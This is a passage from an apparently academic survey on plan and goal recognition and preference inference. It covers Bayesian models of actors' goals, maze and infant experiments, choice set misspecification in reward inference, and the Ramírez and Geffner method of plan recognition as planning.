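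The dislike raises the probability that an actor bound for G begins with C from 0.05 to 0.91. Taken alone, this makes the move almost uninformative, because an actor heading for E or G would now begin with C. The observer then has to rely on what she knows about the actor's favourite destinations. When she considers both the dislike and the favourite destinations, the most probable plan after the same step changes from ACE to ACEG. Both plans go to E next, so she won't find out which is right until the actor either stops there or carries on.

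### Ranking plans by expected utility

When the same actions fit several plans, an observer can work out how much each plan would be worth to the actor. Mao, Gratch and Li (2012), in *Probabilistic Plan Inference for Group Behavior Prediction*, use the actor's preferences to compute the expected utility of each candidate plan, and then use these values to separate competing hypotheses. In its simplest form, the calculation is

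$$EU(\pi) = \sum_x P(x \mid \pi)\,u(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the effects the plan might have and $u(x)$ is how much the actor wants or dislikes each one.

A military example shows why an action's effects need separate values. *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models* (Mao and Gratch, 2005) uses utilities to represent how desirable these effects are. A later paper by Mao and Gratch applies this to a lieutenant whose troop has to support a sister unit. The troop can send one or two of its four squads. Either choice supports the sister unit, but sending two splits the troop, which is undesirable. If the two options were equally effective, any lieutenant who minded splitting the troop would send one squad.

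The choice is harder to predict if the second squad improves the chance of success. Suppose that one squad is enough 70% of the time and two are enough 95% of the time, and that splitting the troop costs 6. If supporting the sister unit is worth 10, sending one squad has an expected utility of 7 and sending two has 3.5. If it is worth 30, the values are 21 and 22.5. The lieutenant should send two squads only if the support is worth more than 24. An observer who knew only that the lieutenant wanted to help and didn't want to split the troop could not predict the decision.

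The observer's confidence in such a ranking should again depend on how reliably the actor picks the best plan. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models*, Ito, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) explore several ways of getting a probability distribution over actions suited to this kind of inference, and try to establish when each one works.

The observer also can't assume that the actor wants every effect of its plan. Mao and Gratch give the example of riflemen who intentionally shoot at the enemy but expose their own position by doing so. Their 2005 model infers only that someone who acts voluntarily intends at least one effect of the action. If only one effect matters to the actor, the actor must have intended that effect.

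### Fixed goals, changing goals and stops along the way

So far the actor has had one destination throughout. In the maze experiments they published in 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether this is what people assume about others. They compared three models of an actor's goals and a simple rule:

- **Fixed goal:** The actor pursues one goal until it gets there.
- **Changing goal:** After each step, there is some chance that the actor switches to another goal.
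- **Subgoal:** The actor may want to pass through another place on the way to its final goal.
- **Latest move:** The goal is probably whatever the actor has just moved towards.

The last of these is the limiting case of the changing-goal model, where a goal lasts only one step and earlier movements don't affect the inference.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move around a grid with three marked goals and a wall. They were told the dot was an intelligent alien. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw complete trips to a single marked goal and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average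 answers.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed to the same goal throughout. The difference came from a few displays where the wall had a gap. An alien heading for the lower right corner could have saved time by going through the gap. When the alien went round the wall instead, participants rated the upper right corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one, even though the last few steps fitted both equally well. The latest-move rule gave the two corners about equal probability. If the alien then turned clearly towards the lower corner, participants changed their minds at once, while the fixed-goal model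 still gave the upper corner a higher probability.

The second experiment is stronger evidence that people allow for changes of mind. People's answers varied from point to point along the path, whereas the fixed-goal and subgoal models produced the same answer for every point because they explain the whole path by one final goal.

The changing-goal model did much worse in the third experiment, where some of the aliens made the same detour on every trip. It treated each detour as a change of mind and predicted more arbitrary changes in future. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. Participants instead inferred that the alien wanted to visit the place where it kept turning. They were more confident when the detour was long and when the alien made it from several starting points, but they didn't infer this if a wall explained the bend in its path.

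Repeated trips help an observer tell a real errand from an invented one. Someone who strays slightly from the direct route home once may have wandered. Baker and colleagues point out that a detour at the same spot every day is better evidence of an errand, and that repeating it from different starting points is better still. People seem to wait for this kind of evidence before inferring an errand. In an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 observers saw a mouse run to cheese by way of an unmarked spot. After one run, they still expected the mouse to take the direct route next time, but their confidence that it would return to the spot grew with each further run.

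No single assumption about goals matched people's answers best in all three maze experiments, but in each experiment the model that matched them best also gave the aliens' movements the highest probability. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants inferred what kind of goals the aliens had while inferring the goals themselves. A program could do the same by giving each kind of goal a prior probability and updating it as the actor moves.

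### How much an actor wants something

The maze models infer which goal an actor has, but not how much the goal is worth to it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people work this out by assuming that others weigh rewards against costs and choose the plan with the highest utility:

$$U = R - C$$

$R$ is the reward the actor expects, and $C$ is the cost of getting it. If Alice will walk five minutes to buy oranges for juice but won't walk twenty, then having juice is worth more to her than a five-minute walk and less than a twenty-minute one. In general, $R$ lies between the highest $C$ she accepts and the lowest $C$ she refuses.

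For an actor who chooses noisily between a plan and doing nothing, the limits become probabilities:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(R - C)}}$$

Suppose the robot thinks that juice is worth either 2 or 8 to Alice, and β is 1. If the effort of making it subtracts 1 from that value, she will probably make it either way, and seeing her do so multiplies the odds of the higher value by only 1.4. If the effort subtracts 5, seeing her make it multiplies those odds by 20. Her choice is therefore much stronger evidence of her preferences when it takes more effort. If Alice takes coffee that is already on the counter, she may prefer coffee, or she may prefer juice but not want to clean the press.

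Infants may make a simple version of this inference. Baker and colleagues' earlier paper describes experiments by Gergely, Csibra and their colleagues showing that infants expect efficient movement. Infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the obstacle was no longer in the way, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight. Infants who had seen it make the same jump with no obstacle looked equally long at both paths.

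Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants also infer how much a character wants something, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In one experiment, a character would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the other. When no barrier then blocked either target, infants looked longer if the character chose the one it had made less effort to reach. Infants showed the same pattern when ramps or gaps replaced the barriers.

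Longer looking is usually a sign of surprise, so these infants apparently expected the character to choose the target it had worked harder for. This is evidence that they ranked the two targets, but they could have done so without anything like a numerical utility. The experiments made the effort easy to see. In ordinary life, an observer has to estimate how much a particular person minds a walk, since that person may have a sore knee or enjoy the exercise. Behaviour alone can't always show whether someone walked because they highly valued the goal or because they didn't much mind the walk.

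An inefficient method can also be part of what the actor wants. In another experiment that Baker and colleagues describe, infants watched a woman switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied this method if her hands had been free. If she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a few copied it, and the others used their hands. When no blanket explained why she hadn't used her hands, the infants seem to have concluded that using her head was part of her goal.

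### Past choices, statements and group membership

Past choices are often the best evidence of what someone wants, but only if the person could have chosen otherwise. Someone who obeys an order may dislike every part of it. In Mao and Gratch's 2005 model, the observer infers coercion if an actor accepts an order it is obliged to follow and there is no sign that it already intended to act that way. But if there are several ways to carry out the order, only the effects they all share count as coerced. For example, if a sergeant is ordered to support the sister unit and could send one squad or two, the decision to support it is no evidence of the sergeant's own wishes, but the number of squads may be.

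Preferences also change. Suppose that each year 1 person in 10 forms a new taste in breakfast drinks, equally likely to be for coffee or juice. If Alice preferred juice last year, there is a 95% chance she prefers it now. If the observer's information is ten years old, the chance is 67%. The changing-goal model treats an actor's movements similarly. It gives old and new movements nearly equal weight when goal changes are rare, and relies mainly on the latest movements when goal changes are common.

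Statements can reveal preferences that the actor has never had a chance to act on. Mao and Gratch treat a request as evidence of what the speaker wants and an order as evidence of what the speaker intends. A counter-proposal is especially informative. If the lieutenant orders two squads forward and the sergeant proposes sending one, the observer can infer that the sergeant knows about both options and wants the second. If the lieutenant then insists on two, the observer can infer that the lieutenant has considered sending one squad and doesn't intend to.

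These rules assume that speakers tell the truth, which may be reasonable within a military unit but often isn't when people are bargaining. A customer who wants a rug has as much reason to call it ugly as one who thinks it is. If both are equally likely to call it ugly, the remark doesn't change the odds that the customer wants it. Coming back to the shop three times in the rain would be better evidence, because a customer who didn't want the rug would be less likely to take that trouble.

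An observer who knows little about a person may have to rely on what other members of the same group want. But a group's average can be accurate and still describe none of its members. Suppose that in each of two offices, 70% of the drinks people choose are coffee and the rest are juice. In the first office, everyone chooses coffee 70% of the time. In the second, 70% of people always choose coffee and 30% always choose juice. Before seeing a new colleague choose anything, the observer should give coffee a probability of 70% in either office. If the colleague then chooses juice, the probability of coffee next time is still 70% in the first office but zero in the second.

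## Capabilities as evidence

A colleague who takes juice because the coffee machine is broken has given no sign that she dislikes coffee. To infer people's preferences from their choices, an observer has to know what else they could have chosen. Those options depend on their capabilities, a word that can mean four different things.

| Sense of "capability" | Alice and the orange press | Where it enters the inference |
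|---|---|---|
| What she can do | The press works and she can operate it | What happens when she tries |
| What she believes she can do | She thinks she can operate it | Which plans she can form, $P(\pi \mid m)$ |
| Which options she notices | She remembers that there is a press | Which plans she can form, $P(\pi \mid m)$ |
| How well she carries them out | She spills half the juice | What the observer sees, $P(o \mid \pi)$ |

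Pynadath and Wellman use "capabilities" to mean what an agent believes it can do, and remark that "knowledge of capabilities" would be a more precise name. Their highway network has no variable for capabilities because they assume that every driver knows all the possible manoeuvres. That assumption is reasonable for changing lanes but would be a poor one for concealing a bomb, which Jack may have learned to do and most travellers haven't.

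Someone can also know how to do something but not think of it. If Alice has forgotten about the press this morning, she won't plan to make juice, just as she wouldn't if she thought she couldn't use the press. The difference matters to a robot helping her, because she would need only a reminder if she had forgotten the press, but a lesson if she thought she couldn't use it.

### The packet she didn't see

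*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shop that sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull packet that holds more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose the robot is weighing two hypotheses: that she values the flashy packet 2 units more than the dull one, or 2 units less. If she saw both, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 gives

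$$P(\text{buys flashy} \mid \text{prefers flashy}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

and 0.12 if she prefers the dull one. The likelihood ratio is about 7.4, so the purchase is fairly good evidence of her taste. If she saw only the flashy packet, she would buy it with probability 1 on either hypothesis. The ratio is then 1 and the robot learns nothing about which she prefers.

Usually the observer isn't sure what the shopper saw. If $q$ is the probability that she missed the dull packet, and this doesn't depend on her taste, the ratio becomes

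$$\frac{q + 0.88(1-q)}{q + 0.12(1-q)}$$

With $q$ at 10%, the ratio falls from 7.4 to 4.3. At 50%, it is only 1.7. The robot can also use her preference and her choice to infer whether she missed the dull packet. If it already knows that she prefers the dull packet and thinks there is an even chance that she missed it, seeing her buy the flashy one makes it 89% sure that she missed it.

A shopper who sees only one packet of peanuts can usually leave without it, so buying it may still show that she wanted peanuts. Young children seem to reason about alternatives in a similar way. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, analyse an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then saw a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and had to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child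 did this twice, with different toys.

| Share of the box that was the toy Squirrel took | Times children chose that toy, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1.67 |

Squirrel took five discs every time, and only the mix of toys in the box changed. Boltzmann choice, with each toy counted as an option, also makes taking the discs stronger evidence of a preference when discs are rarer. If one squirrel likes discs 2 units more than flowers and another likes them equally, taking five discs favours the disc-lover by about 17 to 1 when half the toys are discs, and by about 480 to 1 when 18% are. When all the toys are discs, it favours neither.

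When the box held only discs, children chose the disc an average of 0.96 times out of 2, slightly more than the 0.67 expected from random guessing. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Lucas and colleagues suggest it may have arisen because Squirrel could have left the toys alone. Adding an unseen alternative of this kind to their model brought its predictions closer to the children's answers. If they are right, the preference for the disc should disappear when children know that Squirrel has to take something.

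### When nobody recorded the options

Economists have the same problem with real purchases, because sales records rarely include what buyers considered. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who picks the best item on the first page and never sees her favourite on a later page. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers the item she picked to the one she missed. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, found that ignoring differences in what buyers considered can bias estimates of what people like in breakfast cereal.

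An observer who knows only the minimum number of options a person considered can still infer something about how she ranks the one she chose. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) shows that if there are $n$ options and someone picks the best of at least $k$ that she considered, her choice must be among her $n - k + 1$ favourites. If a shop has five kinds of peanuts and she looked at three or more, she bought one of her top three. If she looked at all five, she bought her favourite. If she may have looked at only one, her purchase could be any of the five.

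Barseghyan and colleagues studied how households choose a car insurance deductible, the amount they pay themselves after a collision. Low deductibles cost more in premiums, so choosing one can look like a strong dislike of risk. But a household may have ruled out high deductibles because it has no cash to spare, or an insurance agent may never have quoted them. The researchers' model could explain the choices only if more than three in four households had chosen from a limited set of deductibles. Once the model allowed for this, low levels of risk aversion were enough to explain the choices, and at least a quarter of households hardly minded risk. Earlier studies had reported aversion so strong that it seemed implausible. The result assumes that households pick the best option they consider, but a household that saw the full list could also have made a poor choice by mistake.

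Choices alone sometimes reveal what people considered. If shoppers always consider everything, a small rise in the price of A should affect sales of B as much as the same rise in the price of B affects sales of A. Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use departures from this symmetry to estimate how often people considered each option. In a laboratory experiment, they recovered both preferences and the chance of considering each item from people's final choices. The method can't be applied to a single choice by one shopper, because it relies on how choices change with prices.

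### Five ways to be wrong about the options

Freedman and colleagues tested how much harm it does when an observer is wrong about a person's options. In their simulations, a person shows a robot a path across a grid, and the robot infers a reward function from it. The robot assumes the person chose from one set of paths, but the person actually chose the best path from a different set.

They sort the robot's mistakes by how the two sets overlap and by where the best path is, judging all the paths in either set by the person's true preferences.

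| Class | Paths the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best path? | Typical effect on the robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some out | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds some | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds some | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

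There is no class B1, because a robot that adds no paths can't have added the best one. Freedman and colleagues also leave out cases where the person's choice is missing from the robot's set, because the robot would then observe a choice it had assumed was impossible and would detect that its assumptions were wrong.

The main experiment used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with varying amounts of lava. A path starts in the top left corner and ends at a goal in the bottom right or after 35 steps, whichever comes first. The reward depends on the lava crossed, the number of steps and whether the path reaches the goal. The robot knows the goal's weight but has to infer the other two. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets of paths on each grid, or 24 cases, from all the paths that would be best under at least one choice of weights.

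They measured the robot's confidence by entropy, which is higher when the robot spreads its belief over more possibilities, and compared it with the entropy the robot would have had if it knew the real set. Regret is the reward, measured by the person's true preferences, that the robot loses by acting on the wrong inference instead of the one it would have drawn from the real set. Regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot towards the truth.

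The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The exceptions were mainly in B3, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. That case made up half of B3's total regret, so B3's mean of 2.059 isn't a good guide to the typical case.

The effects on confidence may not hold elsewhere either. In these cases, a robot that left out some paths was usually too confident. But a robot that left out every path except the one it saw would learn nothing from seeing that path, and could only be less confident than it should be.

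### When the errors cancel out

The mean regrets of A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the real set and the assumed set turns a case of one into a case of the other. Freedman and colleagues prove a general result from this. Let $R(X, c)$ be the true reward that the robot earns after interpreting a choice $c$ as a choice from the set $X$. If the real set is $X$, the robot assumes $Y$ and the person would choose $c$ from either, then

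$$\text{regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\,\text{regret}(Y, X)$$

If each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, an equally likely gain cancels every loss, so the expected regret is zero. This assumes that the robot uses the same prior and β throughout.

The theorem depends on the person making the same choice from both sets. This condition holds in all three A classes, where both sets contain the best path, and is consistent with A3's mean regret of almost zero. The condition fails in B2 and B3 because the person would have taken the best path if it had been available.

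The other condition, that each mistake is as likely as its reverse, is hard to meet outside a simulation. For example, a shop assistant who knows the whole stock will often assume customers were aware of options they never noticed, but will seldom miss an option they did notice.

### How a choice can teach the opposite of the truth

An observer learns from a choice by comparing it with the options she thinks the actor rejected. If all of those options were better for the actor than the one it took, she will draw the wrong conclusion from every comparison.

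In one of the B3 examples, the person could choose only between two bad paths, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that path but not the other. All the alternatives it imagined were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. From the same choice, a B2 robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, because its set also included the rejected path. But its set also contained shorter paths with the same amount of lava as the chosen one, so it still thought that the person liked long walks.

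Freedman and colleagues say that a B2 robot always has some comparison that supports the right conclusion, as long as the person had at least two options. The peanut shopper had only one option. If she would have preferred the dull packet, her case belongs to B2, but the robot learns the opposite of the truth and becomes more confident in it the longer it watches. If she buys the flashy packet three weeks in a row without noticing the other, a robot that treats these as three free choices will favour the wrong hypothesis by about 400 to 1.

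The last experiment replaced random sets with a bias that a real person might have. On a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests a place to stop. The robot's set had one more path, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The person therefore demonstrated a long path through lava, and the robot assumed that they had considered the safer path and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, and the robot was less confident than it should have been, with an entropy change of −0.614. This is a single case, but it shows that one wrongly included option can be enough to mislead an observer.

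Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That is good advice when the actor has probably noticed the best option. Otherwise it leads to mistakes like the one about the peanuts. The observer would then do better to give each possible set of options a probability or to ask the shopper what she saw.

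### Not knowing what the actor's actions do

In the cases so far, the observer knew what each action does and was wrong only about which actions the actor considered. An observer may also lack a full description of the actions. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, give the example of an observer who doesn't know whether a gas cooker needs someone to press a spark button, though the cook knows.

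The observer marks each uncertain condition or effect of an action as "possible". With $K$ of these marks, there are $2^K$ complete descriptions of the actions that might be true, usually far too many to check one at a time. The method instead looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches a given goal. For example, having ground beans is a landmark for making coffee. The observer scores each goal by the share of its landmarks the actor has reached so far. In another version, a landmark counts for less if several goals share it.

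Some landmarks follow from the known parts of the description, and others follow only from the parts marked as possible. The observer also checks the conditions and effects of each action she sees, in case they include a landmark she had missed.

*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* tests the method on thousands of problems from 15 standard planning settings, such as delivering parcels and stacking blocks. The table compares the method with an older version that ignores everything marked as possible. F1 combines the share of returned goals that are correct with the share of correct goals that the program returns, and a perfect score is 1.

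| Share of the action descriptions left uncertain | F1, using the possible parts | F1, ignoring them | Goals returned, using them | Goals returned, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 2.27 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.31 | 1.75 | 3.32 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.98 | 4.85 |

An observer can therefore lose much of her knowledge of the actions and still recognise many goals if she keeps track of what she is unsure about. Watching the actor replaces some of the lost knowledge. When the program used only landmarks from observed actions, F1 was still between 0.63 and 0.71.

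Pereira and Meneguzzi count an answer as accurate if the true goal is anywhere among those returned, so their accuracy figures can be misleading here. In the parcel problems, with 30% of the actions observed, accuracy rose from 66% to 89% as the uncertain share went from 20% to 80%. It rose because the observer returned an average of 3.1 goals instead of 1.5, out of about ten candidates, and not because she had become better at recognising them.

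### Misjudging one's own actions, and missing the target

Agents can be wrong about what their own actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studied this with Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 12 participants crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers used a program to infer, from landing attempts with known targets, the physics under which the participants' play would have been sensible. The inferred game ran more slowly than the real one.

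The program then used this slower physics to infer where each player was trying to go next, and fired the thrusters that would really take them there. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. In a separate simulation, a program that had already learned the actor's beliefs inferred its rewards accurately, while one that assumed the actor knew the real effects of its actions inferred the wrong rewards.

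The method needs several tasks with known goals. With only one, the program could explain any action by assuming the player expected it to lead straight to the target. Even if the program helps the players, that doesn't prove they held false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the real physics may plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. Slow reactions might also produce similar play.

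Poor execution raises a different problem, because the observer sees what the actor did but not what it was trying to do. On a dartboard, 5 is next to 20. Suppose a beginner who aims at 5 hits it 40% of the time, and one who aims at 20 hits 5 by mistake 20% of the time. For an expert, the figures are 95% and 2%. A beginner is then twice as likely to hit 5 when aiming at it as when aiming at 20, and an expert is almost 48 times as likely. If players aim at 5 in only one throw in twenty, and at 20 otherwise, a beginner who hits 5 was probably aiming at 20, while an expert who hits it was probably aiming at 5.

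Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, give a general model of this. If σ describes the player's typical error, the probability of a throw landing at $x$ is

$$P(x \mid \sigma, \beta) = \sum_t P(t \mid \sigma, \beta)\, P(x \mid t, \sigma)$$

where $t$ runs over the places the player might be aiming at. Skill appears twice, because it affects where the dart lands and can also affect where the player aims. Someone who often misses may do better to aim at a part of the board where the neighbouring numbers are also high. But according to Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, most players aim at the triple 20 however good they are, even though this isn't always the best strategy. For them, skill affects only the execution. When skill does affect the plan, it does so through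 what players believe about their own accuracy, so the observer of an overconfident player needs one value of σ for the aim and another for the throw.

### What inability rules out

Suppose airport staff search Jack's bag and find a bomb that could never have gone off. He couldn't have blown up the plane, but he may still have been planning to. On Pollack's analysis, having a plan requires the actor to believe that it can do each act in the plan, and Jack may have believed that the bomb would work. An observer can therefore use the fact that a plan was impossible to rule it out only if the actor knew this at the time.

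Usually the observer can't be sure what the actor knew. If $k$ is the probability that the actor knows it can't carry out the plan, then

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{unable}) = (1 - k)\,P(\text{plan} \mid \text{thinks it is able})$$

Suppose the robot finds that the orange press is broken and thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice knows. If she would make juice with probability 60% when she thinks the press works, the probability that she plans to make juice is 70% × 60% = 42%. She then takes a glass, which, as before, is 18 times as likely if she is making juice as if she is making coffee. The probability of juice rises to 93%, and the robot can be 96% sure that she doesn't know the press is broken. A robot that had ruled out juice because the press was broken would have no good explanation for the glass and no reason to warn her.

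Proof that an agent can't do something is better evidence about what will happen than about what the agent intends, because the agent may not know about the obstacle. If a robot knows that a juice press doesn't work, it can be sure that Alice won't get juice from it, whatever she plans. The proof is stronger evidence about her intentions when she could hardly have missed the obstacle, such as when the press is lying in pieces on the counter.

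Doubt isn't enough to rule out a plan either. If Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that the press works, juice is worth 10 units more to her than coffee, and she loses 2 units by trying, then trying gains her 1 unit on average and she should do it. Pollack's condition is too strict for cases like this, unless the plan is "try the press, and make coffee if it doesn't work".

Ability also doesn't show that a plan is likely. A guest who could easily work the press won't plan to make juice if they think it is too complicated or haven't noticed it.

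People use impossibility as a clue to what others want. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, asked people to infer goals in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. Participants relied most on the player's actions, but they also considered whether a goal was achievable, especially when the actions revealed little. Considering achievability makes sense in Sokoban because the player sees the whole board and can often tell that a box is stuck. It would be riskier in Alice's kitchen, where the press looks the same whether or not it works.

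## Computing the inference when plans are too many to list

Lang's map has nine places, so an observer can list the sensible routes by hand. Most problems are far bigger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a computer-security problem with about $10^{30}$ possible situations, in which a hacker may attack up to ten servers. The formula for combining evidence requires listing every plan and adding up the probabilities, which nobody could do here. The observer needs a way to work out a few plans for each goal and ignore the rest.

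### Two plans for each goal

In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed that ordinary planning software could do most of this inference. A planner takes a starting situation, a description of the available actions and a goal, and finds an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner run a planner on each candidate goal and keep the goal if one of its most efficient plans includes the observed actions in the right order. The method doesn't need a hand-written library of plans, and it allows for the observer missing some of the actions.

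Suppose an actor on Lang's map moves from A to C, and the goal is E, G or H. Only E has a shortest route that uses that road, so the method keeps E and discards the other two. The method again assumes that the actor takes a shortest route, so one wasted move can eliminate the true goal. It also cannot rank the goals it keeps.

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$, and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is

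$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\text{not } O)$$

and the likelihood is

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,\Delta(G,O)}}$$

If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is one half. If the actor can't reach the goal without doing $O$, the likelihood is 1. The observer then multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The program can make the planner include the observed actions without changing the planner itself. It adds a marker for each observed action, and the action switches its marker on only if the marker for the previous observed action is already on. The last marker is on at the end of a plan exactly when the plan includes all the observed actions in order.

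For the move from A to C, with β = 1 and equal priors, the calculation looks like this.

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the move | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | ACE, 2 moves | ADCE, 3 moves | −1 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| G | ACEG, 3 moves | ADG, 2 moves | 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| H | ACAFH, 4 moves | AFH, 2 moves | 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Ramírez and Geffner avoid the simpler method of comparing the first plan with the optimal plan of any kind, because it can miss evidence that favors one goal over another. Their example is an actor who can move up, down, left or right and has three possible goals, one directly above it and the others above and off to the sides. Moving up fits a shortest route to each goal, so the simpler comparison treats all three equally. But the move is better evidence for the goal directly above, because an actor heading there would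 have lost time by starting sideways, while an actor heading for a side goal could just as well have started that way.

The formula saves computation by using one plan to represent all the plans on each side of the comparison. On Lang's map, two three-move routes to E avoid the road from A to C, but the formula counts only one. Counting both would lower the likelihood for E from 0.73 to 0.58. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and each side has a single best plan.

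In their main example, an actor wanders across a grid towards one of six goals, by a path that isn't the shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. After six steps, following the observed path adds 3.17 to the cost of reaching one goal but only 0.83 to the cost of reaching another. With β = 1, the path is about 7.5 times as likely if the actor is heading for the second goal than if it is heading for the first. Neither is the true goal, which becomes clearly the most probable only after step 11.

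### How accurate it is and how long it takes

Finding an optimal plan can be slow, so Ramírez and Geffner also tried a planner that stops at the first plan it finds. The table covers problems in which the observer saw half of the actor's actions. "Top" means the true goal was the most likely or tied for most likely.

| Problem | Candidate goals | Cheapest plans: seconds | Cheapest plans: true goal top | First plans found: seconds | First plans found: true goal top |
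|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 1,423 | 100% | 53 | 54% |
| Moving keys around a grid | 7.5 on average | 203 | 100% | 9 | 100% |
| Attacking servers | 15 | 104 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 813 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| Activities on a campus | 2 | 1.1 | 100% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 219 | 100% | 0.7 | 100% |

With 20 words to consider, the program had to solve 40 planning problems, which took almost 24 minutes on 2010 computers. A third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, matched the accuracy of optimal plans in all six rows.

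The perfect scores are partly due to ties. When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions in the blocks problem, an average of six words tied for first place. The actors in the first four problems were also easy to interpret, because they followed optimal plans, which the formula treats as most likely. Each row is an average of only 15 cases.

### Planning from the actor's point of view

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the actor and the observer both know the starting situation. But a planner works equally well from a starting situation that isn't real, so an observer who knows what the actor believes can give the planner the situation the actor believes in. The actor's capabilities determine which actions the planner can use, and its preferences determine the candidate goals, their priors and the cost of each action.

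The next table shows the posterior when the observer changes one of these inputs. The observed move is still A to C, and β is still 1.

| What the observer knows about the actor | E | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Thinks the road from C to E is closed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Can't use the road from A to D | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Minds the road from D to G as much as three moves | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

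In the second row, the actor's false belief makes its goal harder to identify but its next move easier to predict. An actor who thinks the road from C to E is closed will go to D next whether it wants E or G, so the observer should give D a probability of about 82%. If she ignored this belief, she would expect the actor to go straight to E.

This works only while the belief lasts. If the actor gets to C and sees that the road is open, it will make a new plan, and the observer has to rerun the planner from the new belief. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) extended their approach to actors who can't see the whole situation and whose actions have uncertain results. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) are a standard model of such problems. However, the actor and the observer still share a model of everything except the goal, so the observer can't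 attribute a mistaken model to the actor.

Accounting for uncertainty about the actor's mind requires a lot of computation. An observer considering 20 goals and 10 possible sets of beliefs needs two plans for each combination, or 400 in all.

### Grammars that depend on the situation

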